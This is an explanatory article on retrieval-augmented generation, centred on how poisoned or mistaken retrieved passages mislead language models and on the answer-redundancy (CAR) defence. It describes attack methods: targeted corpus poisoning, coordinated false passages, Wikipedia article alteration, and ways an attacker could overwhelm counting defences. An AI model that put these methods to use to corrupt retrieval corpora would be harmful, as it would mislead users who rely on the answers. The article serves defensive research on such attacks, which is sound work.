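# Answer redundancy and confidence as signals of unreliable retrieved text in language models

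## Retrieved passages, how they go wrong, and what agreement can measure

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system fetches passages from a collection of documents, and a language model then answers a question with those passages in its input. AI search engines and many company help systems work this way. The method depends on the passages, some of which may be irrelevant, out of date, wrong, or planted by someone who wants the model to give a false answer. Operators seldom have the right answer to check against, so researchers have looked for warning signs that don't require one. Some of these signs are based on agreement. An answer seems more likely to be right if many passages contain it, or if the model keeps giving it when the question is repeated or reworded, but whether it is depends on where the agreement comes from.

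### From question to answer

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, described RAG models as combining two memories, the parameters of a trained language model and an external store of text. A model's parametric knowledge is the facts it can produce from its parameters alone. That knowledge has gaps and ends with the training data, and the external store is meant to make up for both.

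The question "What is the name of the highest mountain?", from *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), illustrates the process. An encoder turns the question into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that texts on similar subjects lie close together. Each passage in the collection also has a vector. The retriever scores every passage by the similarity of its vector to the question's and keeps the k best. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) writes this as R(q, D) = Top-k of σ(E(q), E(Dᵢ)), where q is the question, D the collection, E the encoder and σ the similarity function. One of the k passages might contain the sentence "Mount Everest is known as Earth's highest mountain above sea level". The system joins an instruction, the question and the passages into a single prompt. The language model, called the reader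 in this role, then writes the answer, "Mount Everest", one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

No step in this procedure checks for truth. The similarity score measures how closely a passage matches the question's subject, so a passage that names Mount Fuji as the highest mountain scores about as high as one that names Everest. The reader may answer "Everest" from parametric knowledge even when its prompt contains only Fuji passages, or it may abandon an answer it would have got right unaided because a passage contradicts it. Yang, Ma and Du (2026), in *RAGStress*, call this weighing of context against memory "arbitration". They use the term to describe behaviour, without making a claim about the mechanism inside the model.

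### How retrieval goes wrong

The mildest fault in a retrieved passage is irrelevance. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) includes a search result for the question of when the Titanic set sail. The result concerns the right voyage but doesn't answer the question, because it gives the ship's arrival at Queenstown on 11 April 1912, the day after it left Southampton. An irrelevant passage can still cause an error, even if every sentence in it is true. *Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* (Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata, 2025) gives the example of a question about who sings a certain duet with Reba McEntire. The correct answer is Linda Davis, but a reader model given only a passage about an album of McEntire's other duets answers "Trisha Yearwood".

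Corrupted retrieval is a narrower term for a set of retrieved passages in which at least one supports a false answer, by accident or by design. Researchers use the word "corruption" inconsistently. Xiang and colleagues reserve it for malicious passages, while Yang and colleagues also apply it to passages that have only lost their useful content. They call one such type "relevance poisoning", although no attacker is involved.

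Many false passages are honest errors. Yang and colleagues list the usual causes as data-entry mistakes, misread characters in scanned documents, and old content that nobody removed. They also distinguish text that asserts something false from text that only withholds information. A model can fall back on its parametric knowledge when information is missing, but it has to override a false statement. In an example from Cattan and colleagues, a source gives the release date of the fifth season of *Prison Break* as 30 May 2017, which is when the last episode aired. The first aired on 4 April. They classify this as misinformation, though it reads more like a mix-up than a lie.

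Passages may also conflict with one another without any of them being false. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) gives an example about Michael Jordan's birth year. One document gives 1963 for the basketball player and another gives 1956 for a professor of the same name, and both are right. A third document gives 1998, which is false, and a fourth is noise. Cattan and colleagues add conflicts of opinion, answers that complement each other (whether public transport beats driving depends on the city), and counts that were correct when written. For example, pages on how many countries recognise same-sex marriage give 35, 37 or 38 depending on their date.

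A passage can also conflict with the parametric knowledge of the model reading it. *MillStone* (2025) cites a survey by Xu and colleagues that distinguishes this from conflict among passages and from conflict within the model's learned knowledge, which shows when different prompts produce different answers. According to *Conflicts in Texts* (2025), a common cause of conflict between a passage and the model's memory is that the world has changed since training, in which case the passage is right and the memory wrong. Such a conflict should therefore not be treated as evidence against the passage.

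Poisoning here means deliberately adding false evidence to the collection. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) defines it as an attack in which someone picks a target question, such as "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?", and a target answer, such as "Tim Cook", and adds texts to the collection so that the reader gives that answer to that question. Tran and colleagues distinguish this from backdoor attacks, which stay dormant until a trigger appears, and from prompt injection, where the retrieved text carries an instruction to the model. *Consistency Is the Attack Surface* (Li, Guo and Xu, 2026) describes coordinated poisoning, in which several passages in different wording support the same false claim.

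A single poisoned passage can be word for word the same as an honest mistake. Across several passages, though, people who make mistakes independently will often make different ones, whereas an attacker can repeat one chosen false answer. Honest errors can also agree, as when ten pages written before a change of chief executive all name the former one.

### Four kinds of agreement

"Consistency" and "agreement" cover at least four measurements, which differ in what one holds fixed and what one varies.

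| Agreement across | Held fixed | Varied |
|---|---|---|
| Passages | The question, the retrieved set and one predicted answer | The passage in which one looks for that answer |
| Augmented queries | The answer sought, the collection and the reader | The query, and through it the retrieved passages |
| Repeated samples | The question, the passages and the reader | The random choice of tokens |
| Isolated answers | The question, the retrieved set and the reader | The part of the retrieved set that the reader sees |

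Measuring agreement across passages takes one run of the reader and some counting. Answer redundancy is the number of distinct retrieved passages that contain the predicted answer. *Defending Against Disinformation Attacks in Open-Domain Question Answering* (Weller, Khan and colleagues, 2022) uses this number in a rule called Confidence from Answer Redundancy (CAR), which classifies a prediction as confident when the number exceeds a threshold. Because passages are counted by string matching, if the predicted answer is "Everest", a passage that uses only the mountain's Nepali name, Sagarmatha, is not counted, but one that mentions Everest in an unrelated context is.

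To measure agreement across augmented queries, the system generates further questions that should lead to the same answer and runs a new retrieval for each. In Weller and colleagues' example, an attacker has changed Barack Obama's birthplace on his Wikipedia page, but a differently aimed question may retrieve his mother's page, which still gives the true birthplace. Sun, Liu and Shao (2026), in *CQC-RAG*, describe a closely related method that rewords the question but, instead of retrieving again, uses a reranker to re-sort one fixed pool of documents for each rewording. This changes which passages the reader model receives or their order, but if the pool has no accurate passage on the point, rewording cannot supply one.

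Sampling consistency comes from work on reasoning without retrieval. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, run the same prompt through a model many times, sampling tokens according to their probabilities, and take the most frequent final answer. The idea is that sound lines of reasoning, even when they differ, tend to reach the same answer more often than faulty ones do. Variants such as semantic entropy group the answers by meaning, then measure how spread out they are. In RAG, the retrieved passages are part of the fixed prompt, so the method measures how consistently the model answers given those passages, but adds no new evidence about whether the passages are true.

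To get isolated answers, a system shows the language model one passage, or one small group, at a time. Xiang and colleagues give an example with six passages in three groups of two. Each group produces one answer, so a single malicious passage can affect only one of the three. Comparing the answers then requires deciding which ones count as the same, since "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are different strings.

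The four measures can give different results in a single case. Suppose the retriever returns six passages for the mountain question: four that name Everest, a packing list for trekkers, and a planted one that names Mount Fuji. With all six in its prompt, the reader answers "Mount Fuji". Answer redundancy for that answer is 1, which is low and correctly signals a problem. Ten repeated samples may well all give "Mount Fuji", which looks like excellent agreement. Given one passage at a time, the reader answers "Everest" four times and "Fuji" once. For the packing list it can only guess or fall back on parametric knowledge, so a fifth vote for Everest would not come from the passages. An augmented query about the peak that Hillary and Tenzing climbed in 1953 would probably retrieve histories of the expedition and not the planted passage.

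If the attacker plants four passages, leaving only one accurate passage and the packing list, the redundancy of "Mount Fuji" rises to 4 and most of the isolated answers become "Fuji". Of the four measurements, only the fresh retrieval still has a good chance of producing a different answer, and only if the attacker did not anticipate the new query.

### Three tasks

Papers put these measurements to different uses, and success at one is easy to mistake for success at another.

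Weller and colleagues try to recover the right answer. Their system uses agreement to choose among candidate answers and is scored on how often its final answer is correct, so it need not flag a problem. Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata try to predict whether an answer is wrong, whatever the reason. They define uncertainty as the reader's chance of error given the question and the retrieved passages. Li and colleagues try to detect corrupted retrieval, which concerns the passages themselves, whatever the reader made of them. They test how well a score separates poisoned retrievals from benign ones, and their detector does not judge which claim is true. This is difficult because benign passages about the same fact also resemble one another.

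An invented example shows how much the tasks differ. Suppose 20 of 100 questions have corrupted retrieval, and the reader answers 12 of those incorrectly, along with 10 of the other 80.

| | Reader wrong | Reader right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted retrieval | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| No corrupted passage | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 22 | 78 | 100 |

The 22 errors and 20 corrupted cases overlap on only 12 questions. In the 8 corrupted cases with a right answer, the reader relied on the uncorrupted passages or its parametric knowledge. The 10 errors without corruption may come from irrelevant passages, a misreading or an ambiguous question. A perfect alarm for wrong answers would flag all 22 errors, but it would miss 8 of the 20 corrupted cases, and 10 of its flags would be for questions where no passage supports a false answer. A defence that corrected 9 of the 12 errors under corruption would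 raise the number of right answers from 78 to 87, possibly without identifying a single bad passage.

### The measures

Exact match (EM) is the share of answers identical to an accepted answer after normalisation, which removes differences such as capital letters, so "mount everest" matches "Mount Everest". Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata point out that matching by tokens still marks "5" as wrong when the accepted answer is "five", and they use a language model to judge accuracy instead.

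Attack success rate is the share of attacked questions on which the reader gives the attacker's chosen answer. If all 20 corrupted cases above were attacks and 9 of the 12 errors were the answer the attacker wanted, the rate would be 45% (9 in 20), though the reader was wrong 60% of the time. Li and colleagues also report the rate with a different denominator, counting only the questions where at least one planted passage reached the reader. If the attacker had targeted 25 questions and got a passage through on 20, the same 9 successes would give a rate of 36% over all targeted questions and 45% over those 20.

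Clean accuracy is accuracy when no passage has been poisoned, and it is used to measure how much a defence lowers accuracy when there is no attack. For example, if a system answers 80 of 100 questions correctly without the defence and 74 with it, the defence lowers clean accuracy by six percentage points.

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often answers with that score are correct. For example, about 80% of answers with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. Agreement between samples is not automatically calibrated, so if nine out of ten samples match, we can treat that as a 90% chance of being correct only after checking that about 90% of such answers are correct.

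AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only how well a score ranks cases, not how well it is calibrated. It is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting half. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1. With wrong answers as the positive cases, the example has 22 × 78 = 1,716 pairs of a wrong and a right answer. If the wrong answer has the higher score in 1,287 of those pairs, the AUROC is 0.75.

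A detector's AUROC depends on which cases count as positive. A perfect alarm for wrong answers has an AUROC of 1 on its own task, but a lower one as a detector of corrupted retrieval. There are 20 × 80 = 1,600 pairs of a corrupted and an uncorrupted case. The alarm ranks the corrupted case higher in the 12 × 70 = 840 pairs where only that case has a wrong answer, and it ties in 680. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (840 + 340) / 1,600, or about 0.74. A perfect detector of corruption, graded on wrong answers, gets about 0.72.

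## The original experiment: new queries and answer counts against altered Wikipedia pages

Weller and colleagues first circulated their defence in 2022 and published it in March 2024 as a short paper at a European computational linguistics conference. The question-answering models they tested are now old, so the numbers are only of historical interest. The experiment still matters because it introduced CAR and shows fairly clearly where counting answers can and can't help.

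The experiment's premise is that a fact about a well-known subject usually appears on several Wikipedia pages, and that a vandal seldom alters all of them. A defence based on this premise needs a way to find the other pages and a rule for when to trust them over the pages retrieved first.

### The procedure

As usual, the retriever fetches 100 passages for the user's question, and the reader predicts an answer. A separate language model then writes more questions. Weller and colleagues used a version of GPT-3 for this and asked it for "10 new wildly diverse questions with different words that have the same answer". For example, it turned a question about when anybody last walked on the moon into one about the date of the last manned mission there.

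The prompt calls for diverse questions because a close paraphrase would tend to retrieve the same passages again, but some of the new questions have a different answer. For a question about the year Picasso died, GPT-3 also produced questions about his age at death and the cause. These can still work as searches, since a page that gives his age at death probably gives the year too. After tuning on development data, Weller and colleagues chose to use the new questions only to search. For each one, the retriever fetches another 100 passages, and the reader answers the original question from those. Nearly all the new questions brought in at least 20 passages that the original had missed, and many brought in 100.

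CAR then labels each prediction as confident or not, based on its answer redundancy in the 100 passages given to the reader. The threshold k, also tuned on development data, is 5, so a confident prediction must appear in at least six passages. Weller and colleagues don't present this yes-or-no result as a probability that the answer is right.

The resolution rule has three steps:

1. If the original prediction is confident, return it.
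2. Otherwise, take the predictions from the new searches and discard those that are not confident.
3. Return the most frequent answer among the rest.

The description of the rule leaves open what the system should return if no prediction survives the second step.

Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, had already found that the reader's own confidence, an alternative to counting strings, can be almost unaffected by the amount of conflicting evidence. They altered different proportions of the passages that contained the correct answer and checked whether the reader then gave that answer a lower probability. On one dataset, the probability fell in 48% of examples when they altered a quarter of those passages and in 52% when they altered all of them. A count of answer strings at least depends directly on the passages.

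The defence requires one call to the question-writing model, then up to ten more searches and ten more runs of the reader. Weller and colleagues estimate that the call costs about $0.0002 with ChatGPT and treat the cost of the searches as negligible, so the reader is the main expense. An operator could avoid most of that expense on easy questions by skipping the new searches when the first prediction is confident, because the rule never uses them in that case.

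### Two invented cases

Suppose a user asks who designed the Marlow Street Library, an imaginary building by an imaginary architect, Edith Crane. A vandal has changed her name to Thomas Hale throughout the library's own page. The first search returns three passages from that page, which name Hale, and four from other pages, which name Crane. The Hale passages rank highest, and the reader answers "Thomas Hale". Three passages are too few for a confident prediction, so the system turns to the ten new searches, with these results:

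| Prediction | Searches that led to it | Passages containing it, per search | Votes after CAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas Hale | 5 | 3, 3, 3, 2, 2 | 0 |
| Edith Crane | 4 | 9, 8, 7, 6 | 4 |
| Ruth Bell | 1 | 11 | 1 |

A plain majority vote would return Hale. CAR discards all five Hale predictions, so Crane wins with four votes to one for Ruth Bell, the mayor who opened the building. The reader model incorrectly output her name as the architect, and CAR kept that prediction because eleven passages mention her for other reasons.

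Suppose the vandal has also altered the pages on the street, Crane's firm and the history of the town. The first search returns twelve passages that name Hale and one that names Crane. The reader answers "Thomas Hale" with a count of twelve, so the system returns the false answer at once and ignores the new searches, even if all ten would have led to pages the vandal missed.

The vandal may need fewer than four pages, because CAR counts passages rather than pages. Chen and colleagues, who worked with the same retriever as one of Weller's systems, used 100-word passages, so a long article about the library could supply all twelve by itself. Copies of one statement are weak evidence because they share an origin, but each adds one to the count.

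### The simulated attack

Weller and colleagues took their test questions from Natural Questions, a set of queries people typed into Google, and TriviaQA, whose questions come from trivia websites. They used Wikipedia as the document collection for both.

They created the false passages with a method from *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre and colleagues, 2021). It applies to questions whose answer is a named person, date, number, organisation or location, and replaces every mention of the answer in a passage with another entity of the same type. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the method changes the year the Buffalo Bills, an American football team, won their division from 1995 to 1936.

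A substitute of the right type fits the grammar but can be absurd. In one of Weller's examples, the question is about the first name of the singer Van Morrison, which is George. The altered page gives his full name as "Boutros Ghali Ivan 'Van' Morrison". A person would notice this straight away, but the reader model answered "Boutros". Someone trying to deceive people would write something more plausible, so the experiment tests whether a system can recover from a false string more than whether it can handle skilled disinformation.

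The attack targets whole articles, as a vandal would. For each question separately, Weller and colleagues altered between 1 and 100 of the articles that supplied the first 100 passages. Altering an article changes every passage in it that contains the answer, so one article can give the reader several false passages. At around 40 altered articles, the attack covers all 100 passages and the scores level off.

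If a new search returned a passage from an article already under attack, the reader received the altered text. Articles that only the new searches found stayed genuine even at the highest level of attack, so the simulated attacker accounted for the user's question but not the ten new queries. This favours the defence, because someone who had read about query augmentation might alter those articles too. The simulation is a better model of a vandal who edits only the obvious page.

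Weller and colleagues tested the attack on two readers, FiD and ATLAS. FiD (Fusion-in-Decoder) encodes each passage separately with the question, then uses all of them to generate its answer. ATLAS combines passages in the same way but uses a different retriever, trained jointly with the reader. ATLAS had the best results on both datasets at the time.

They also kept only the questions that the undefended system answered correctly before the attack, so that system scores 100% by definition when no article has changed.

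### Exact match under attack

The table gives FiD's exact match scores, as percentages, for 1, 10 and 100 altered articles. "New passages" are those from the new searches, and "random" means that the system uses one generated question, picked at random.

| | Natural Questions, 1 | 10 | 100 | TriviaQA, 1 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 50.1 | 9.3 | 2.6 | 87.0 | 49.4 | 13.8 |
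| Random, new passages | 46.9 | 10.8 | 6.7 | 79.4 | 42.7 | 28.9 |
| Majority vote, new passages | 49.4 | 11.1 | 7.2 | 83.8 | 48.2 | 28.9 |
| CAR rule, original passages | 65.3 | 16.8 | 4.4 | 89.7 | 60.6 | 19.2 |
| CAR rule, new passages | 63.9 | 18.5 | 9.1 | 90.8 | 62.8 | 33.2 |

The gain of nearly 20 points reported in the abstract comes from TriviaQA with 100 altered articles, where the full defence scores 33.2%, compared with 13.8% without it. Even with the defence, about two in three answers are still wrong. On Natural Questions with the same number of altered articles, the defence raises exact match from 2.6% to 9.1%, a gain of about one question in fifteen.

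Lighter attacks affect the two datasets differently. On Natural Questions, altering one article halves accuracy, and the full defence raises it from 50.1% to 63.9%, recovering a little over a quarter of the loss. On TriviaQA, the same attack lowers accuracy by only 13 points, so there is less to recover. Weller and colleagues found that TriviaQA questions have many more retrieved passages containing the answer, and a single article holds a smaller share of them.

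ATLAS does better throughout and improves by similar amounts. With one altered article, the full defence raises its score from 69.4% to 78.1% on Natural Questions and from 91.6% to 95.1% on TriviaQA. With 100 altered articles, its score rises from 7.8% to 17.5% on Natural Questions and from 29.3% to 47.2% on TriviaQA.

Oddly, the undefended reader still gets some answers right when the attack covers every passage. Weller and colleagues examined 20 such answers from FiD on TriviaQA by hand. In 65% of them, the answer appeared nowhere in the passages, so FiD must have drawn on parametric knowledge, typically for an easy question such as which country Dubrovnik is in. In the other 35%, the attack had missed a variant of the name. For a question about a dance craze, the list of accepted answers included "Charleston dance" and "The Charleston" but not "Charleston" alone, so that form remained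 in the text. Missed variants probably account for some of the accuracy at the highest attack level, with or without the defence.

### Counting and searching do different jobs

The full defence combines two components, and the paper's appendix has enough results to separate their effects. In the version with original passages, the system runs no new searches. As before, it keeps the original prediction if it is confident. Otherwise, the reader answers the generated questions from the same 100 passages, and the system takes a vote among the confident answers.

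With one altered article on Natural Questions, this version scores 65.3%, slightly more than the 63.9% of the full defence. New searches without CAR score below the undefended system's 50.1%, with 46.9% for a random one and 49.4% for a vote among them, so the whole gain comes from CAR. The original passages stay slightly ahead with two and three altered articles, and the new ones overtake them at five. ATLAS shows the same pattern on this dataset, except that the new passages overtake only at ten altered articles.

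These small leads are weak evidence. Weller and colleagues repeated the FiD experiments using an open model, Vicuna, to write the new questions, and got similar results. The undefended system doesn't use generated questions, yet its scores also differ between the two sets of runs, by up to three points on TriviaQA and nearly two on Natural Questions, so something else must have varied, perhaps the choice of substitutes. A difference of 1.4 points between two versions of the defence is within that range. The results do support the conclusion that new passages add nothing measurable on Natural Questions while the attack is small.

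Counting answers helps even with passages the reader model, FiD, has already processed, apparently because FiD relies mostly on a few of them. Chen and colleagues altered a quarter of the passages that contained the answer. FiD changed its answer in about 8% of examples when they chose these passages at random, and in about 30% when they chose the highest-ranked ones. The correct answer appeared an average of 16.7 times among the 100 passages on Natural Questions and 21.5 times on TriviaQA. An attack on one prominent article can therefore mislead FiD while leaving most mentions of the correct answer in place. Because the false answer has a low count, the system queries again, and this time FiD may give the correct answer, which the unaltered passages still contain.

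Heavy poisoning removes those other mentions. With 100 altered articles on TriviaQA, CAR on the original passages adds only 5.4 points to the undefended score of 13.8%. One random new search, without voting or counting, adds 15.1 points, bringing the score to 28.9%. A majority vote over all the new searches also scores 28.9%, and CAR raises this to 33.2%. In this setting, most of the benefit comes from reaching pages that the attacker did not alter, and the counting rule adds a little more.

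The count also starts to favor the false answer. In the framework of Longpre and colleagues, one substitute replaces the answer throughout. If the attack does this across all the articles, the false answer appears in as many passages as the true one did, which on the averages above would be about 17 on Natural Questions and 21 or 22 on TriviaQA. Either is several times what CAR requires. The second invented case is therefore close to what happens on an average question under the heaviest attack. This is consistent with the very small gain on Natural Questions, where CAR on the original passages raises exact match from 2.6% to 4.4%.

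Weller and colleagues write that methods with new passages outperform those with the original ones. This is true of the random choice and the majority vote, but partly because both do very badly on the original passages. With the original passages and one altered article, FiD scores 50.1% on Natural Questions when given the user's own question and 29.6% when given a randomly chosen generated question. On TriviaQA the score drops from 87.0% to 53.0%. The passages are the same, so the drop must come from the change of question. Many of the generated questions evidently ask for something else, as the one about Picasso's age does, or are worded in a way that makes FiD phrase its answer differently.

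A new search sometimes succeeds by reordering passages that the original search had already found. In one of Weller's examples, the question is which river Ed Stafford was the first person to walk along. Stafford's altered Wikipedia page says "Panthers River", and the reader repeats it. A new question moves a passage from another page to the top of the list, and the reader then correctly answers "Amazon". Both pages were among the top three results for both questions.

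### The majority vote as a point of comparison

The published paper compares CAR with an earlier defence and finds it far better. The earlier one comes from Pan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models*. They had GPT-3.5 write false documents, added one for each question to a collection of Wikipedia pages or news articles, and measured how much worse several systems became at answering. To limit the damage they proposed to "divide and vote". The system sorts the retrieved passages by relevance into k groups, gets a separate answer from each group, and returns

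a_v = argmax over a_j of Σᵢ I(aᵢ = a_j),

where aᵢ is the answer from group i and I is 1 if two answers match and 0 otherwise. This is simply the most frequent answer. In the terms used here, it is a vote among isolated answers.

Exact match rose from 30.1% to 33.3% against documents written to support a chosen false answer, from 27.3% to 30.7% against real articles with the false answer edited in, and from 23.7% to 29.0% against documents that repeat the false answer ten times. Warning the reader that some passages might be misleading was less reliable. It helped against the first type of document, hurt against the second and had no effect against the third. Giving the reader more passages also did little to reduce the effect of the false ones, which is consistent with the reader relying on only a few passages.

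The size of the gain from voting is a little uncertain because it is unclear which model was the undefended baseline. The results caption lists FiD with 50 passages, but the three baseline figures are identical to those Pan and colleagues report elsewhere for GPT-3.5 with ten passages. If the baseline was GPT-3.5, it scored 37.1% before the attack, and voting recovered between a third and a half of the loss.

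Weller and colleagues call these gains minor and use the name "majority vote" for the method in their own results, but their vote differs from Pan's. Each of their votes comes from a new search with its own 100 passages, so the altered article can turn up in several searches and sway several votes. In Pan's system, a false passage can affect only one vote. The 49.4% in the table is therefore a fair score for voting over new searches, and CAR improves on it a good deal. Neither paper tested how CAR compares with a vote among isolated answers on the same attack.

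### What the gap of 65 points measures

To test CAR itself, Weller and colleagues split the predictions on Natural Questions, with one altered article, into confident and unconfident groups. Exact match was about 65 points higher in the confident group. That is a large gap for a rule that only counts strings, and it is the paper's best evidence that answer redundancy helps identify correct predictions.

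CAR's confidence label gives information about whether the answer is right. The test can't show whether CAR detects corrupted retrieval, because every question was attacked. Even when CAR classed a right answer as confident, the article behind it had been altered. Measuring the false alarm rate would also require questions that hadn't been attacked. On ordinary questions, a low answer count may only mean that the subject is obscure, and Weller and colleagues' first explanation for a low count is that the retriever found few relevant documents.

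The filter on questions makes errors look more closely tied to attacks than they are in practice. Since the undefended system answered all the test questions correctly beforehand, its wrong answers under attack can almost always be attributed to the attack. A real system also makes mistakes without any attack, but the filter removes the questions that would show them. It also discards many questions. When Chen and colleagues applied the same two conditions, a correct answer beforehand and an entity as the answer, they lost 70 to 80% of Natural Questions and 60% of TriviaQA.

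Weller and colleagues also report the gap only for the lightest attack in the experiment, where the fewest passages support the false answer. With more altered articles, false answers would pass the threshold more often, and the gap would presumably shrink.

### Questions that suit the defence

The filter also means that the undefended system scores 100% when no article is altered, so a defence can only match or lower that accuracy. The reported results begin at one altered article, so it is unknown how often the full defence would replace a right answer with a wrong one when there is no attack. This could happen when a correct answer appears in only two passages, because it would count as unconfident and the new searches may lead the system to choose another name that happens to be common.

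The selection of test questions may also have influenced the choice of rule. The test used only questions that the original search had once answered correctly, which gives an advantage to a rule that favours the original search. Weller and colleagues tried a vote among confident predictions that gave no priority to the original question, and it consistently did worse than the published rule. A vote that counted the original prediction equally with the others did about as well as the plain majority vote, and comparing the counts for the original and new predictions did much worse. The order might differ on a test that also included questions the original search had answered incorrectly.

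The method also benefits from its test questions, because Natural Questions and TriviaQA mostly ask about popular people, places and events with wide coverage on Wikipedia. Weller and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that people who spread disinformation usually target well-known subjects, and they expect the method to be less effective for obscure ones. Their argument is reasonable for Wikipedia vandalism but applies poorly to a company's internal documents, where a single page may be the only one that states a given rule or price. In that case, no new query can find a second source, and a threshold of more than five passages would class nearly every correct answer as unconfident.

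The paper doesn't make fully clear how many new questions the defence needs. Weller and colleagues varied the number and found that exact match rose with each addition. Even one new question helped, and more than ten might have helped further. But the plot's caption gives the setting as one altered article with an undefended score of 50.1%, while the appendix lists five articles and 17.5%. Both pairs of figures match the results for FiD on Natural Questions, so either could be the error. The full defence adds a similar number of points in both settings, 13.8 with one article and 12.2 with five, but the relative increase is 28% in the first and 70% in the second.

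### CAR and current readers

No one appears to have published a re-run of CAR with a reader from 2025 or 2026, though a paper about another defence could include one that has gone unnoticed. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) compares seven defences under a range of attacks but does not include CAR. *CAR* (2026) uses the same abbreviation for a confidence-aware method of reranking passages. That method is unrelated to answer redundancy, and its reported gains in ranking quality are not evidence for or against Weller's rule.

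The missing test matters because CAR depends on the reader copying its answers from the passages, as FiD mostly did, and current readers probably do this less. Chen and colleagues found that FiD gave an answer absent from all 100 passages in only 3.4% of cases on Natural Questions and 6.2% on TriviaQA, and they warned that answers from memory would not stay so rare in models with much more parametric knowledge. If a modern reader correctly answered "Croatia" from memory despite a set of altered passages, the count would be zero and the system would class the answer as unconfident. If it instead repeated a false answer that six of the passages contained, the system would return that answer.

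## Theory: when agreement supports an answer and what voting can guarantee

CAR treats an answer found in six passages as better supported than an answer found in two. Whether that is right depends on how the passages came to agree. If sources make their mistakes independently, ordinary probability gives how much support each extra source adds. If they copied each other, or one person wrote several of them, that calculation no longer applies. Researchers who study attacks therefore assume instead that the number of bad passages is limited, and work out what those passages could change.

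### Independent sources and copies

Suppose a question has two possible answers and five sources each give the right one with probability 0.7. If their errors are independent, the probability that at least three are right is

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.837.

When sources are better than chance, the majority is more reliable than any single source, and its advantage grows as more sources join (Condorcet's jury theorem, 1785). The effect reverses when sources are worse than chance. If each of five sources has a 0.4 probability of being right, the majority is right only 31.7% of the time.

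Now suppose that three of the five sources copied their answer from the same original. Those three always agree and form a majority, so the vote matches the original's answer whatever the other two sources say, and is right with probability 0.7. Someone who knew about the copying could count the three as one source and take the majority of three independent answers, which would be right with probability 0.784.

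Likelihood ratios give the same result and apply to each passage separately. A likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing a piece of evidence if an answer is right, divided by the probability of seeing it if the answer is wrong. A source of this kind names Everest with probability 0.7 if Everest is right and 0.3 if the answer is Fuji, so its ratio is 7/3, or about 2.33. Each independent source that names Everest multiplies the odds by that ratio, so five of them raise even odds to about 69 to 1, a probability of 98.6%.

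A copy has a ratio of 1 because it repeats the original's answer whether or not it is correct, so it leaves the odds unchanged. If three of the five sources share an origin, five statements in favour of Everest count as only three, and the probability that Everest is right is 92.7%. Copying matters more when the sources disagree. If the three sources that share an origin name Fuji and the two independent sources name Everest, Fuji wins the vote three to two, but the probability that Fuji is right is only 30%.

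Real passages often fall between full copying and full independence. If a second source copies the first half of the time and otherwise reaches its answer independently, its agreement has a ratio of 0.85/0.65, or 1.31. Using that figure requires knowing how often sources copy, which is hard to tell because a reworded copy looks much like an independent report.

Agreement between honest sources is stronger evidence on open questions, because wrong sources can give many different answers. On the two-way question, two independent sources that agree are right 84% of the time. If wrong answers were spread evenly over ten names, two that agree would be right 98% of the time. Errors aren't always spread like that, though, since outdated pages may all give the same wrong name, as may planted passages.

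### A redundancy model from information extraction

Researchers in information extraction faced a similar problem before language models answered questions. Their programs collect facts from text, for example by treating whatever follows "cities such as" as the name of a city. Some of what the programs collect is wrong, but correct names tend to turn up more often than wrong ones. In *A Probabilistic Model of Redundancy in Information Extraction*, Downey, Etzioni and Soderland (2005) worked out how often an extraction appears should affect the probability that it is correct.

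An older formula, noisy-or, gives this probability as 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the probability that a single extraction is correct and k is the number of times it appeared. With p = 0.9 and three appearances, the result is 99.9%. The formula does not depend on how much text the program read.

The model of Downey and colleagues represents the text as an urn full of labelled balls. Some labels are correct, others are errors, and a label can be on many balls. The program draws n balls, putting each one back. If f is the share of balls with a given label, the probability that a label drawn k times is correct is

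P(correct | k of n) = Σ over correct labels of fᵏ(1 − f)ⁿ⁻ᵏ ÷ Σ over all labels of fᵏ(1 − f)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

Suppose each ball in an urn carries one of 2,000 correct labels or one of 2,000 errors. Correct labels are on 90% of the balls, and labels of the same kind are equally common. In 10,000 draws, a correct label should appear 4.5 times on average and an error 0.5 times, so a label that appears three times is correct with probability 0.93. In 20,000 draws, the averages double to 9 and 1. The probability that a label appearing three times is correct then falls to 0.20, because an error is more likely than a correct label to be drawn exactly three times.

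This is a problem for any fixed threshold, including CAR's. How strongly six mentions support an answer depends on whether the retriever found ten passages on the subject or ninety. A better rule would adjust the threshold to the number of relevant passages, but that would first require estimating how often right and wrong answers recur.

With labelled training examples, Downey and colleagues found that their model did about as well as two standard classifiers, support vector machines and logistic regression. Its assumptions suit ordinary extraction errors better than attacks. It assumes that draws are independent, that the frequencies of correct and wrong labels are known or can be estimated, and that correct labels are usually on more balls than wrong ones. Copied web pages make the draws dependent. An attacker who plants passages is a bigger problem, because he decides how many balls have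 the false label. The model also estimates frequencies over thousands of labels. A single question usually has only one correct answer, so the frequencies would have to come from other questions, which may not resemble it.

### A limit on the number of bad passages

The alternative is to assume that the attacker can write anything in up to k′ of the k retrieved passages and coordinate them fully, then check whether the output could change. For a vote among isolated answers, we can check this just by counting votes.

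Suppose ten passages produce seven votes for Everest, two for Fuji and one abstention. The most damaging replacement moves a vote from Everest to Fuji, which shrinks the lead by two. Everest still wins 5 to 4 after two such replacements but loses 5 to 4 after three. In general, the winner is safe against k′ replacements if its lead is larger than 2k′.

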